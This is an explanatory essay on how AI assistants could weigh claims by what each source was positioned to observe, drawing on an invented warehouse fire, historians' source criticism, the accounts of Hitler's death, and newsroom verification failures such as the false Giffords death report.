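# Teaching AI assistants to weigh claims by what the source could have observed

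## What a source's vantage is

A source's vantage is how well placed it was to observe the particular thing it asserts. A passenger on a train that derails has a good vantage on how the carriage moved and a poor one on what the signals showed. AI assistants draw on claims from people whose vantages vary widely, including witnesses, reporters, press officers, columnists and users. Researchers have begun to ask whether an assistant should give less weight to sources that could not have observed what they assert, and how developers could teach it to do that well. Much of the thinking they can use is older than computers, because historians, editors, judges and philosophers all had to decide how much to trust what other people say.

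### A warehouse fire

In this invented case, a warehouse burns at 2:10 a.m., and people disagree about whether an explosion came before the fire. There are five sources.

- A night guard at the gate says he heard a bang and then saw flames.
- A company spokesperson, who arrived at 9 a.m., says the fire came first and some of the stock burst later in the heat.
- A newspaper quotes the guard.
- A columnist who read the newspaper writes that the explosion shows how careless the company was.
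- An investigator, who examined the wreck three days later, reports window glass far out in the yard with no soot on it, a sign that the panes broke before smoke reached them.

The plainest difference between them is access. A source has access if it perceived the event or examined traces or records the event left. The guard perceived it, and the investigator examined traces. The spokesperson did neither, since whatever happened at 2:10 was over by nine, but she would gain access if she examined the alarm log or the camera footage.

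The guard gives a firsthand report, which is a person's statement about what they perceived. The investigator's report is firsthand too, but only about the glass; the explosion is her inference. The newspaper article is a secondhand report because it passes on what someone else said. The newspaper is a relay, meaning a person or outlet that passes on a report without adding an observation. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, use "relay" in nearly the same way in a test of language models with 500 constructed scenarios. Their relays transmit an observation faithfully because the experimenters wrote them that way. But a real newspaper can turn "I think I heard a bang" into "a guard heard an explosion" without anyone lying.

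The columnist is a commentator, a source that interprets or judges events it did not observe. He may be right that the company was careless, but he adds no evidence about whether there was a bang.

Four of the five sources put the explosion first and one puts the fire first, but counting sources is a mistake here because the reports of the guard, the newspaper and the columnist all descend from one original observation, made by a man at a gate at 2:10. An original observation is a single act of observing from which one or more reports descend. The investigator's examination is another. Two reports are independent when they descend from different original observations and neither source influenced the other. The guard's and the investigator's reports are independent only if reading about a blast in the newspaper did not prompt her to look for signs of one. Zhang and colleagues make the general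 point that several speakers can state the same conclusion while relying on one piece of evidence.

An interested party is a source that gains or loses depending on whether people believe it. The spokesperson is one, because if the explosion came first, that would point to what the company kept in the building. The guard may be one too, if his job depends on whether he was awake. A track record is how often a source's earlier statements proved true, and the example so far doesn't include one for anybody.

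Discounting a report means letting it change a belief less than an honest, well-placed witness's report would. This is different from disbelieving it. A reader who discounts the column completely still believes in the explosion as much as he did after reading the newspaper. How much to discount a report depends on how likely the source would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

### The same source on a different claim

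A source's vantage depends on the claim being weighed, so the five sources would rank differently for a different question about the same fire.

| Source | Did a bang come before the flames? | What caused it? | What did the building hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Well placed: he was at the gate and could hear and see | Badly placed: the walls were in the way | Knows only what he saw pass the gate |
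| Spokesperson | Badly placed: she arrived seven hours later | Badly placed | Perhaps best placed: she can read the stock records |
| Newspaper | No better than the guard | No better than whoever it quotes | No better than whoever it quotes |
| Columnist | No better than the newspaper | No better than the newspaper | No better than the newspaper |
| Investigator | Fairly well placed, through traces | Best placed of the five | Partly: some residues survive |

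An assistant that learned to rank company spokespeople last on every question would discard what may be the best evidence on the third. If it instead learned to trust eyewitnesses on every question, it would give the guard's theory of the cause as much weight as his account of the bang.

Small children can make this distinction. *Gaining Knowledge via Other Minds* (Robinson, Butterfill and Nurmsoo, 2011) describes earlier experiments in which an informant told three- and four-year-olds about a hidden toy. The children believed her about its colour only if she had looked at it, and about its softness only if she had felt it. In the paper's own first experiment, 150 children aged three to six guessed which of three toys was in a box and could change their answer after the informant marked a picture. Children who had to stand up and look over a barrier to see her mark matched her choice an average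 of 1.08 times out of two when she had looked in the box, and 0.37 times when she had only guessed.

But when the children had to ask the informant for her suggestion, even four- and five-year-olds asked no more often if she had seen inside the box than if she had not. Weighing a claim one has already heard seems to be a separate skill from knowing whom to ask, and an assistant with a search engine needs both.

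*Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz, 2018) draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why people need such judgements. People need information about the risks and opportunities around them, but they are in different places at different times, so they have to pool what they each find out. The philosopher Edward Craig asked what someone in that situation would look for in an informant. According to *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018), part of his answer is a property that the inquirer can detect and that correlates closely with being right on the question at hand. The paper's example is being at the top of a tree when the question is whether a tiger is approaching the village. Being up there would not help an informant tell whether the well water is safe.

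Being present does not guarantee a good view. Zhang and colleagues vary the quality of an observation by withholding part of the label that identifies the thing observed, while leaving the reported value readable. The guard would have the same problem if he saw flames at a loading bay but could not tell which bay it was.

### Track record, prestige, honesty and expertise

Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for checking both speakers and what they say. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for this. They contrast vigilance with blind trust, but not with trust itself, because watching one another makes it possible for people to trust.

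A vigilant listener checks a source's vantage, which is easy to confuse with other things the listener checks, such as track record. A track record averages over statements made from many different positions, so listeners who rely on it can blame a person for errors caused by the position. Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, tested whether children allow for this. They hid a toy in a tunnel, where a player could either look at it or feel it, and had a puppet name the wrong toy three times in a row. For 35 of the children, the puppet had an excuse because it had felt a toy that could be identified only by colour, or looked at one that could be identified only by hardness. For the other 32, the puppet had the right kind of access and was still wrong. Then, in both groups, the puppet was given the right kind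 of access and contradicted the child's own guess. Of the children whose puppet had an excuse, 71% believed it on both trials. In the other group, 11 of 32 did, a pattern no different from chance.

The result does not hold for every task. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, children did not excuse a speaker who had misnamed familiar objects while wearing a blindfold. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be stricter about the names of things, which they will use again, than about one toy in one tunnel. Either way, it is reasonable to excuse errors that a source made because it could not observe the answer. Suppose the night guard has three times guessed wrongly, from his post, what set off an alarm. Those errors are evidence about how well he guesses at things he cannot see, but only weak evidence about how well he hears. Language models complicate this, because some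 of those that Zhang and colleagues tested could almost always name the source with the better record but barely changed their answers when the records were swapped.

Prestige has even less to do with vantage than track record does. The columnist may well be the best known of the five. Sperber and colleagues point out that trust ought to vary with topic, audience and circumstances, but that adjusting it this finely takes mental effort, so people often fall back on general impressions. They cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after a tenth of a second or with no time limit, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73. This suggests that such impressions form quickly, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

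Kusch and McKenna's account of Craig suggests how a reputation stops depending on any particular position. People start to recommend informants to one another, then treat the recommendation itself as the sign of a good informant, even when they can see none of the original signs, such as a position in a treetop. Similarly, a famous byline may rest on years of good reporting from places where the writer was present, and readers extend that trust to his account of a fire he only read about.

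Honesty is a separate matter. For Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. In their example, Joan knows a lot about Japanese prints and her word on them is usually good, but a buyer should be more careful if the print is hers to sell, although her knowledge is the same. The spokesperson is in Joan's position when she describes what the warehouse held. She may know better than anyone, but she has a reason to shade the truth, and the remedy is to get the stock records. When she describes the order of events, the trouble is that she was not there, and the remedy is to find someone who was. An assistant that labels both claims "company source, treat with caution" will not know which remedy to look for.

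An honest and careful witness can still have a poor vantage. Williams divided truthfulness into accuracy and sincerity. A review of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains accuracy as weighing the evidence carefully before accepting a belief, and sincerity as telling others what one believes. The reviewer then imagines a lookout who shouts that a bear is coming when the figure is an enemy in a convincing bear suit. The reviewer uses the case to dispute Williams's view of truth, but it also shows the limits of a vantage. The lookout is sincere and as careful as anyone could ask, but from where he stands a bear and a man in a bear suit look the same. Similarly, a guard outside a wall may be unable to tell an explosion from a falling roof.

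Expertise is the hardest of these to distinguish from vantage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and named five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The list does not include whether the expert was present. That matters little in a dispute about monetary theory, where there was no event to observe. In the warehouse case the omission is essential, because a fire scientist who has never visited the site could have all of the investigator's training without her access.

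But training also extends a source's vantage, because a trained person with access to the traces can observe more in them. The guard could walk past that clean glass every day for a week and learn nothing from it. Expertise still cannot replace access when the claim is about what happened on one particular night.

Other claims do not require having seen the fire. A chemist who has never heard of the warehouse can say whether heat can burst an aerosol can. Sperber and colleagues note that some content, such as a logical proof, is believable no matter who states it. The columnist's argument that the company was careless is not a proof, but if he starts from agreed facts, a reader can check his steps, and his absence from the scene is no reason to reject them.

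### How claims reach an assistant

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write answers. The model cannot observe the warehouse directly, and the claims it works with reach it in four ways.

Training text is the assistant's largest source of claims. Each page slightly changes the numbers inside the model, which usually keeps no record of which page a claim came from. If the fire happened years ago, the guard's words and forty rewrites of them were mixed together in training. Search results arrive when a question is asked, often with an outlet's name and a date. From these the assistant can learn who published a claim, but not necessarily who saw the event. Documents that a user supplies can contain several vantages, as the investigator's report would if it quoted the guard on one page and described the glass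 on the next.

A user's own statements can be firsthand reports, such as "I live across the road and the bang woke me", or commentary, such as "It was obviously an explosion" from someone who read the column. The assistant usually cannot verify either, but it can ask how the user knows.

Robin K. Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, treats a chatbot's answer as a kind of testimony and asks who is giving it. She suggests it could be everyone who wrote the text, taken collectively. On that view, an answer carries some extra information about what many people say on the topic, and she adds that its usefulness depends on how coherent and how diverse those people are. Diversity matters most here, because forty rewrites of one guard's quotation are coherent but contain only one observation. Hill is discussing training text, but an assistant that summarises ten search results can merge them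 in the same way.

An assistant asked about the warehouse might reply that multiple sources report an explosion before the fire, though the company disputes this. That reply is accurate, but it would mislead readers into thinking that several people heard a bang and that someone at the company has grounds to deny it. In a slightly longer answer, the assistant could say that a guard at the gate heard a bang before he saw flames, that an investigator later found glass that fits his account, and that a company spokesperson who arrived seven hours afterwards says the fire came first. Readers could then discount each claim according to what its source was able to observe.

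## How historians ask what a source could have known

Historians did not witness most of the events they write about, so they depend on other people's claims roughly as much as an assistant does. Over two centuries they have developed a procedure, called source criticism, for deciding which claims to rely on.

In 1824 the German historian Leopold von Ranke published a critique of his predecessors alongside his first book. One was Francesco Guicciardini, a statesman whose history of Italy readers had accepted as an insider's testimony. Ranke argued that Guicciardini had taken much of it from other people's books. The historian David Henige, quoted on the blog Vridar (2015), writes that Ranke called a source primary only if it was at least contemporary with the events. Ranke's English and American readers reduced his method to a few slogans, one of which was to value participants and eyewitnesses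 above other sources.

Even an eyewitness may be guessing. In their 1898 manual, the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos complained that scholars still declared an author trustworthy or not after asking only vague questions, such as whether he was sincere and well informed. They replaced that verdict with a long list of questions.

### The order of the questions

The historian first finds out who produced a document, when, and whether the author copied from something older. This shows only where the document came from. A letter can be authentic, meaning that its supposed author really wrote it, and still be full of mistakes.

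Next the critic separates the document into individual claims. A record of a sale contains a date, a place, a seller, a buyer, an object, a price and terms, and a clerk could get any of them wrong and still get the rest right. Suppose the night guard's full statement reads, "At ten past two the solvent drums went up, and then the whole building was alight." He could have read the time off a clock, and he heard a bang. But the drums were behind a wall, so he must have inferred that they exploded, and from the gate he could see perhaps one side of the building. The critic judges each claim separately because accepting the whole statement would mean accepting a guess about the drums, while rejecting it over that guess would mean discarding his evidence of the bang.

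Historians therefore judge each assertion rather than the whole document. Langlois and Seignobos had noticed colleagues classing authors as trustworthy or untrustworthy, then doubting everything a minor chronicler wrote and accepting everything Thucydides wrote. Louis Gottschalk repeated the rule in his American manual, *Understanding History* (1950), telling historians to establish the credibility of each detail separately, whatever they thought of the author in general.

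The critic then asks whether the author could have observed each thing he asserts. According to the French manual, this takes more than being present. An observer may stand where he cannot see or hear well. He may be too busy to look, as soldiers are in battle, or he may lack the experience to understand what is in front of him. Some authors could have observed an event but didn't, like reporters who describe meetings they never attended. Other facts, such as what a whole army did, cannot be observed by one person alone. For those, the critic asks what data the author had and how well he put them together. A general's account of his own battle is mostly secondhand, because he relies on what his officers told him.

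Langlois and Seignobos thought the most important question was when the author wrote the observation down, because anything written later is a recollection, and recollections get mixed up with one another. They therefore told historians to distrust memoirs as they would secondhand documents, even though the memoirist had been there.

The last group of questions concerns what the author wanted readers to believe. After working through all the questions, a critic usually has only probabilities. Langlois and Seignobos allowed one exception: a statement is "null and void" if its author could have had no information about the fact. If the company spokesperson has nothing to go on but her arrival at nine, her claim that the fire came first falls under this rule, though it may still be true.

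The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because the critic has to know that the author could not have had any information. The spokesperson may have watched the camera footage or telephoned the guard before she spoke. A critic who has only a two-line quotation from her cannot rule that out, and should find out what she was relying on before rejecting the statement.

Langlois and Seignobos also wrote that when only one person reports a fact, as is common, historians should not assert it themselves, however honest that person is. They should attribute it by name, as in "Thucydides states" or "Caesar says". An assistant can attribute a claim in the same way, using about six words.

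### Primary for which question?

Historians' best-known labels for sources are less useful here than they look. A "primary source" need not be an eyewitness account, though many people take the term to mean that. According to the Society of American Archivists' entry for *primary source*, newspaper articles from the time of an event traditionally count as primary, even when the reporter only compiled what witnesses said. Both the newspaper that quoted the guard and the column would qualify.

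The label is more useful when tied to a question. According to one definition in UNT Libraries' *Scholars’ Definitions of Primary Sources*, the same document may be primary in one investigation and secondary in another. The column is a secondary source on whether a bang came before the flames, but a good primary source for a historian studying how people in the town talked about the company that week.

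Henige warns against using "primary" more loosely, for whatever surviving source is closest to the events, even if it dates from centuries later. If the guard and the investigator had both died without leaving a statement, the newspaper might be the closest surviving source, but that would not put it in a better position to know what happened.

Marino (2022) argues in *Rethinking Historical Thinking* that historians rarely reject a source for being inaccurate. He gave ten sources on the Battle of Passchendaele, fought in 1917, to two experts on the First World War, fourteen doctoral students in other fields of history and fourteen high-school students. He had picked each source because it was unreliable in some way, and they included a novel, a painting and the memoirs of David Lloyd George, the wartime prime minister. He asked everyone why each source might mislead and how they would use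 it anyway. Their answers included using the sources as evidence of how people remembered the battle and of their attitudes and values. Because Lloyd George published his memoirs seventeen years after the battle, they are weak evidence of what happened there, but they are strong evidence of what he wanted readers to think in 1934.

### What the author wanted

Historians use the word "tendency" for the way an author's purposes slant an account. Langlois and Seignobos listed the motives that produce it. An author may want a practical advantage, which they thought was true of most official documents. He may favour one group or dislike another, be vain, or want to please the public or tell a better story. He may also be filling in a form. For example, a signature on the minutes of a meeting shows that a person agreed to them, but it is much weaker evidence that he was there.

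They added that the critic should ask what interest the author *thought* he had, which may differ from the interest the critic would have had in his place. They also warned that people lie for groups as well as for themselves. If the guard works for a security contractor, he may care more about the contractor's reputation than about the warehouse company's.

When a statement damages the impression its author was trying to make, he probably believes it. Lawyers and historians both rely on such admissions against interest, but they are easy to misread. Langlois and Seignobos thought Charles IX of France was boasting falsely when he declared himself responsible for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, though his statement looks like a confession. An Athenian who speaks ill of Athenians may be attacking a rival party. Langlois and Seignobos would therefore treat a statement as an admission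 only where the critic knows what effect the author wanted to have and which group he cared about.

Suppose the guard admits that he was dozing until the bang woke him. He could lose his job over this, so the admission is probably sincere. It also weakens his account, because he was asleep and could not have seen whether there was smoke before the bang.

Historians also value details that an author had no reason to invent. Even a false story needs a true setting, and authors tend to get it right because they have nothing to gain by changing it. If the guard mentions in passing that the yard lights were off, a historian would probably accept it. But the detail doesn't show that the rest of the guard's story is true. Langlois and Seignobos warned that a wealth of precise detail impresses inexperienced readers but guarantees nothing, since a liar can take real details from another night.

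### How Hitler died

For six months after the war in Europe ended, well-placed people gave the public contradictory accounts of what had happened to Adolf Hitler.

| Who | When (1945) | What they asserted | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Dönitz, Hitler's successor | 1 May | Hitler had died fighting that afternoon | He was far away, in Schleswig-Holstein |
| Soviet authorities | June | Nobody had found his remains and he was probably alive | They held the site |
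| Dwight Eisenhower, as the press reported him | 6 October | There was "reason to believe" he was alive | He depended on what others told him |
| Hanna Reitsch, a test pilot | October | He was dead | She had been in the bunker but left before the end |
| Bunker staff | Autumn | He shot himself on 30 April and others burned the body | They were there |

Dönitz is the simplest case. His broadcast, which the National Archives' *Hunting Hitler Part VI* describes, said Hitler had fallen "at the head of his troops" on the afternoon of 1 May. It was wrong about both the day and the manner of death. Joseph Goebbels had sent Dönitz word from Berlin and left the form of the announcement to him. *The Hunt for the Führer* (RealClearBooks, 2019) stresses how far Dönitz was from Berlin and how little he knew. That is enough for a critic to discount his account, without considering that he still had soldiers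 to command and so had a motive for a heroic version.

The Soviet announcement fails for the opposite reason. MI5's *Hitler's last days* says it was false and that, by Russian accounts, Soviet troops had dug up the bodies. At the Potsdam conference that summer, Joseph Stalin suggested that Hitler might be in Spain or Argentina. No document explains why, but The Spectator's *Why won't Hitler conspiracies die?* suggests that he wanted to undermine Marshal Zhukov, embarrass hostile governments and hide the failings of the Soviet investigation, which would make him the best informed of these sources but among the least honest.

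In September 1945 British intelligence asked Hugh Trevor-Roper, a young Oxford historian in uniform, to find out what had happened to Hitler. Bradsher (2015), in *Hunting Hitler Part VIII*, records that Trevor-Roper had just been telling colleagues about a shoot-out in a Berlin park, a story he had heard from captured German officers and later realised was pure fantasy.

He concentrated on the ten days between 22 April, when Hitler sent much of his staff away, and 2 May, when Berlin fell, and looked for people who had been in the bunker then. Those who had left on 22 April knew nothing of Hitler's death, but they could tell him who had stayed behind. He sent a list of thirty-three names to prison camps in all the Allied zones. He also went to the bunker, sketched its layout and worked out what each room was for, which helped him question witnesses. He found seven witnesses to the last days,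 and judged that they could not have made up a story together that would survive his questioning. On 1 November he told the press that Hitler and Eva Braun had died shortly after 2:30 p.m. on 30 April. He had examined the rival versions and found that they rested "on no valid evidence whatsoever".

Even the people in Hitler's bunker saw only part of what happened when he died. Nobody saw the shot, because he and Eva Braun died in private, and aides found the bodies afterwards. One bunker guard came late to the garden and was startled to see the two corpses burst into flames, apparently by themselves. He could not see the group standing in a doorway, one of whom had just thrown a burning rag. Hitler's driver had watched someone pour the petrol. The guard could therefore reliably report the fire but not its cause.

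An American intelligence officer, Major Edward Saxe, graded the findings separately in a memorandum of 9 October. He treated the suicide and the burning as established but noted that the evidence on what happened to the bodies afterwards was less complete. In 1956 a court in Berchtesgaden used interviews with forty-two people who had been with Hitler in his last days to put the death at 3:30 p.m., an hour later than Trevor-Roper had.

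Eisenhower's aide, who had heard the conversation, said Eisenhower had only remarked that he could not prove Hitler was dead. That remark fairly described the evidence Eisenhower had, but the press reported it as news about Hitler.

### When the witness is wrong

People who were at the scene disagreed about what happened in the Gulf of Tonkin on the night of 4 August 1964. The crews of two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported an attack by torpedo boats. Captain John Herrick, who commanded them, interviewed men who claimed "positive visual sightings", and VVFH, a veterans' group, still cites these accounts as proof that the attack was real. Yet Herrick also sent an urgent retraction at 1:27 a.m., according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident*. James Stockdale, a navy pilot overhead, later wrote that he had "the best seat in the house" and saw no boats,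 according to an NSA history. ADST's *The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* (2014) attributes the episode to false radar images. The night was moonless and overcast, and boats had attacked one of the ships two days earlier, so the crews had reason to expect another attack and may have been sincere in reporting one.

Questions can also change what a witness reports. Langlois and Seignobos warned that every question suggests its own answer, or at least the form of one, and that the person asking usually doesn't know the facts. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer tested a similar idea in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974) by showing 150 students a short film of a car crash. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "smashed into" in place of "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later they asked everyone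 whether there had been broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group remembered some, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those who weren't asked about speed.

Most of the "smashed" group still answered correctly, but the verb more than doubled the number of false reports. A journalist who asks the guard "What did the explosion sound like?" has already suggested the word "explosion" to him.

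A witness's confidence is a better guide to accuracy than the old manuals allowed, though only in narrow conditions. Langlois and Seignobos thought a critic could learn nothing from the "accent of sincerity", since practised liars have more of it than hesitant honest men. John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed the research on police line-ups in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017) and concluded that a confident first identification is usually right if the police have run the line-up properly. Among other things, the line-up must include only one suspect, who must not stand out. The officer in charge must not know which person is the suspect, and someone must record the witness's confidence on the spot. Confidence expressed months later in court is much less informative, because by then other people may have told the witness that she chose correctly.

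This research concerns recognising a stranger's face, and it may not apply to reports of whether a bang or a flash came first. Still, it supports the historians' view that the first record matters most. By the time a newspaper reader or an assistant learns how certain a witness is, the witness's statement has usually passed through several conversations and an editor.

Physical traces don't have this trouble with memory. Ernst Bernheim's German manual of 1889 distinguished the remains an event leaves behind from the tradition people hand down about it. Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier write in their modern manual, quoted in Vridar's *How Historians Work* (2012), that historians can trust oral sources only as far as outside evidence of another kind confirms them. By that standard, the clean window glass in the yard matters more than a second person's memory of a bang.

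### Historians and students at Lexington

In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high-school students to think aloud while they read eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. The documents included eyewitness accounts, a school textbook and an extract from a novel. He also asked them to rank the documents by trustworthiness.

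The historians looked at who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, and the students did so 31% of the time. The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel, partly because its description of farmers standing their ground contradicted accounts from both sides. One student with perfect grades ranked the textbook first because he thought it was "just reporting the facts".

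Knowledge of the period doesn't explain the difference. The students were strong, and two of them could identify more names and terms from the Revolution than one of the historians. A medievalist who could identify only a third of them still read the documents much as the specialists did. This suggests that knowing about an event and checking who is describing it are separate abilities, which matters for language models because they have taken in far more facts than any of these readers.

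With only sixteen readers, the percentages give a rough picture of two groups and shouldn't be taken as measurements of historians in general. Marino also objects that studies of this kind treat ranking sources by reliability as the core of historical skill, when historians spend much of their time finding uses for unreliable ones. Looking at the author's name first is only a start, since a reader can do it every time and never ask what that author could have seen.

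One of the eight documents, a diary entry by Ezra Stiles, president of Yale College, shows the difference. Stiles wrote that the British commander, Major Pitcairn, insisted until he died that the colonists fired first, but that he "did not see who fired first" and yet believed that "the peasants began". The two historians whose reactions Wineburg prints, one of them from his pilot interviews, focused on the word "peasants" and what it revealed about Stiles's snobbery. Pitcairn's admission matters more for the question of who fired first. It weakened his own side of the argument, so he probably meant it, and it means that his claim was an opinion about a shot he had not seen anyone fire.

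## How newsrooms and courts trace secondhand reports

Historians can't ask Ezra Stiles exactly what Major Pitcairn told him. Reporters and lawyers mostly deal with living people, so they can trace a secondhand claim to whoever first made it and ask questions. Newsrooms have rules for doing this in minutes, while courts take months and have stricter rules because a mistake can send someone to prison.

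### What a reporter does with a claim

Steve Buttry, the main author of *Accuracy*, an Online News Association guide for digital journalists, says many reporters fail to ask the key question, "How do you know that?" He warns that even senior officials jump to conclusions or rely on unverified information from their staff.

A reporter who asked the warehouse spokesperson this question would learn where to look next. If the spokesperson has watched the camera footage, the reporter asks to see it. If the shift manager told her that the fire came first, the reporter calls the shift manager. If she says only that the company is confident, there is probably nothing to trace. Buttry advises publishing the source's answer along with the claim.

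The next step is attribution. In *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the Associated Press tells its staff to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. Reporters should put the attribution in the same sentence as the fact and repeat it later in the story unless the source is obvious. Attribution alone doesn't tell readers what the source could have observed. "The fire came first, a company spokesperson said" is properly attributed, but readers also need to know that she arrived at nine.

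The place name at the top of an agency story helps show where the reporter was. Reuters' *Standards & Values* notes that readers take a byline to mean the writer was in the place named, so the agency allows a byline only if the writer, or the reporter whose notes the writer used, was there. Websites that rewrite the story often drop both the byline and the place name.

The reporter then looks for someone who saw the event. Reuters considers its own journalist or camera "generally the best source on a witnessed event". In an earlier version of its handbook, Reuters (2012) wrote "always" instead of "generally". "Generally" is more accurate, because a Reuters camera beside the guard would have recorded the bang but not what happened behind the wall.

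Both agencies have stricter rules for anonymous sources. AP accepts them only for information, not opinion or speculation, and only from people in a position to have accurate information. It also routinely requires more than one independent source. Reuters tells reporters to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. This separates what the source could have observed from track record and motive, which people most often confuse with it. In exceptional cases, Reuters will publish on the word of one anonymous source who is trusted and has direct knowledge, but the story needs special authorisation.

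The Associated Press (2006) made a similar exception in its statement of principles. It told reporters to hold a story while they looked for further sources, but allowed that one authoritative source could sometimes be enough if the information was so detailed that nobody could doubt it. Langlois and Seignobos, however, warned that precise detail guarantees nothing. The exception is safer if the reporter also establishes that the source could have observed those details.

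News agencies also have to decide when to repeat other outlets' reports. In The Baron's *Top editor denies Reuters has abandoned accuracy for speed* (2009), a senior Reuters editor told critics that Reuters picked up important stories from normally reliable media "in a position to know what they are reporting". He defended quoting CNN on news in its home country and Sky on the Lockerbie bomber, a story Sky had followed closely. So Reuters judged an outlet's reliability separately for each subject.

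Finally, reporters should tell readers what they could not establish. Reuters advises, "Be explicit about what you don't know." A story about the warehouse might add that the spokesperson did not say how she knew the fire came first, and that the company has not released its camera footage.

### Two sources who were not at the hospital

On 8 January 2011 a gunman shot the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson, Arizona. At 12:01 p.m. local time NPR, the American public radio network, reported that she was dead. NPR had two sources, one in the county sheriff's department and one in Congress. Giffords was in surgery and survived.

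When NPR wrongly reported that Gabrielle Giffords had died, Brad Holland, a Tucson lawyer, was sitting with her mother outside the operating room. He called his friend Ted Robbins, an NPR correspondent, who called New York to get the report withdrawn. The duty editor answered that NPR had two sources. According to This Is Tucson, Robbins remembers replying, "That's not good enough," because his own source was an eyewitness. By his account, NPR then stopped the report, but MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011), which draws on a column by NPR's ombudsman, says the editors told him they were sticking to it.

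Holland had not seen the operation either, but he was in the building with a close relative, whom the hospital would probably tell first. Neither the sheriff's office nor Congress had comparable access to information, unless someone at the hospital had called them. According to MPR News, Scott Simon, another NPR journalist, said afterwards that even two sources are unreliable if they are "not in a position to know something". NPR kept its two-source policy but added that the best sources in such a case would be the hospital or the family.

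CNN, Fox News and the New York Times quickly repeated the false report that Giffords had died. The Arizona Daily Star posted it with credit to CNN and NPR, then withdrew it after her spokesman said she was alive. The manager of a Tucson television station that also reported her death said that four independent sources had given reporters the wrong information, and that NPR, Fox News and CNN already had the story. He gave no sign of having checked whether those four sources had heard it on the news. AP didn't report the death (Poynter, 2012).

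### Many policemen, one set of fingerprints

Circular reporting happens when several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from the same statement. Sometimes an outlet confirms its story by citing another that relied on it. More often, the reports share an original source that nobody has looked for.

On the evening of 11 October 2019, the French newspaper Le Parisien reported that police at Glasgow airport had arrested Xavier Dupont de Ligonnès, whom French police suspected of murdering his wife and four children in 2011. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) confirmed the story at 9:01 p.m., and much of the French press followed. By the next day, a DNA test had shown that the arrested man was someone else, a retiree who divided his time between Scotland and the Paris region.

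Both newsrooms had followed the second-source rule. Le Parisien had five police sources and AFP had four, though some may have been the same people. A French television journalist said in The Connexion's *Questions over wrongly arrested Xavier Dupont de Ligonnes French killer case in Scotland* (2019) that she had called senior police officials, who "confirmed 100%" that the arrested man was Dupont de Ligonnes. She added that the officials were relying on their Scottish counterparts. Officers in Scotland had compared the fingerprints, and the French officers had only heard about the comparison.

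French police said the Scots had told them of a partial match. Expatica's *Scottish police deny bungling check in French murder case* reports that Police Scotland insisted it "never confirmed, either publicly or privately" who the man was. Nobody has settled which account is right. In either case, all the French confirmations came from one examination in Glasgow with an uncertain result, and the front-page reports left out the word "partial".

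Renaud (2023), in *Repairing Deviant Journalistic Practice*, studied 54 articles in which six French newspapers discussed the mistake. Many blamed the Scottish police, the speed of online news or AFP. The proposed remedies were mostly to follow existing rules more carefully, which would have helped only if reporters had also asked each policeman whether he had seen the fingerprints. A lawyer quoted in L'Humanité came closest to identifying the problem when he said that getting the same information from five policemen is not cross-checking.

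Two details in Renaud's study show that an outlet's behaviour can be a poor guide to what it knows. L'Humanité was the only one of the six that never published the false story, because it lacked the staff to check it that night. Libération reported the arrest cautiously online and credited Le Parisien, then stated it as fact in its printed edition. Someone who read only the printed version could not have known that the paper had been in doubt.

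### "I was there"

Anyone can write "I was there", so journalists check that a witness was present before relying on the account. According to IJNet's *The BBC's best practices for verifying user-generated content*, the broadcaster's desk for material from the public often begins by contacting the person at the scene. In First Draft's interview *How NPR’s Standards & Practices Editor thinks about journalism ethics*, the editor described checking whether a photograph of earthquake damage was actually from an earthquake three years ago, and whether the person who posted it took it. A picture can pass the first check and fail the second, since someone in another city can post a neighbour's genuine photograph of tonight's fire.

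PBS, the American public television network, tells producers to confirm that news from social media comes from an authentic account and to check images for manipulation, for example by examining the metadata. This information is stored in the image file and can include the time, place and camera model. AFP's *How we work* adds reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online. AFP's fact-checkers may not rely on an AI-detection tool alone to decide whether an image is synthetic.

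Suppose a man posts a video of the burning warehouse and writes that he heard two blasts from across the road. A journalist would ask him for the original file, search for older copies and compare the roofline with satellite pictures to work out where he stood. Even if all of this checks out, a video that starts at 2:16 shows only that he was there six minutes after the fire began. The journalist still has only his word for the blasts, and has to ask where he was at 2:10 and what woke him.

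An assistant usually cannot phone a man who says he was at an event. It can look for a newsroom that has phoned him, and it can describe him as someone who says he was there.

### Checking from a desk

Ordinary readers can't phone witnesses either. Mike Caulfield, an American researcher who teaches students to check online claims, reduced the process to four moves called SIFT.

- Stop before reading on or sharing.
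- Investigate the source, by finding out who is behind the page.
- Find better coverage of the same claim.
- Trace claims, quotes and media back to their original context.

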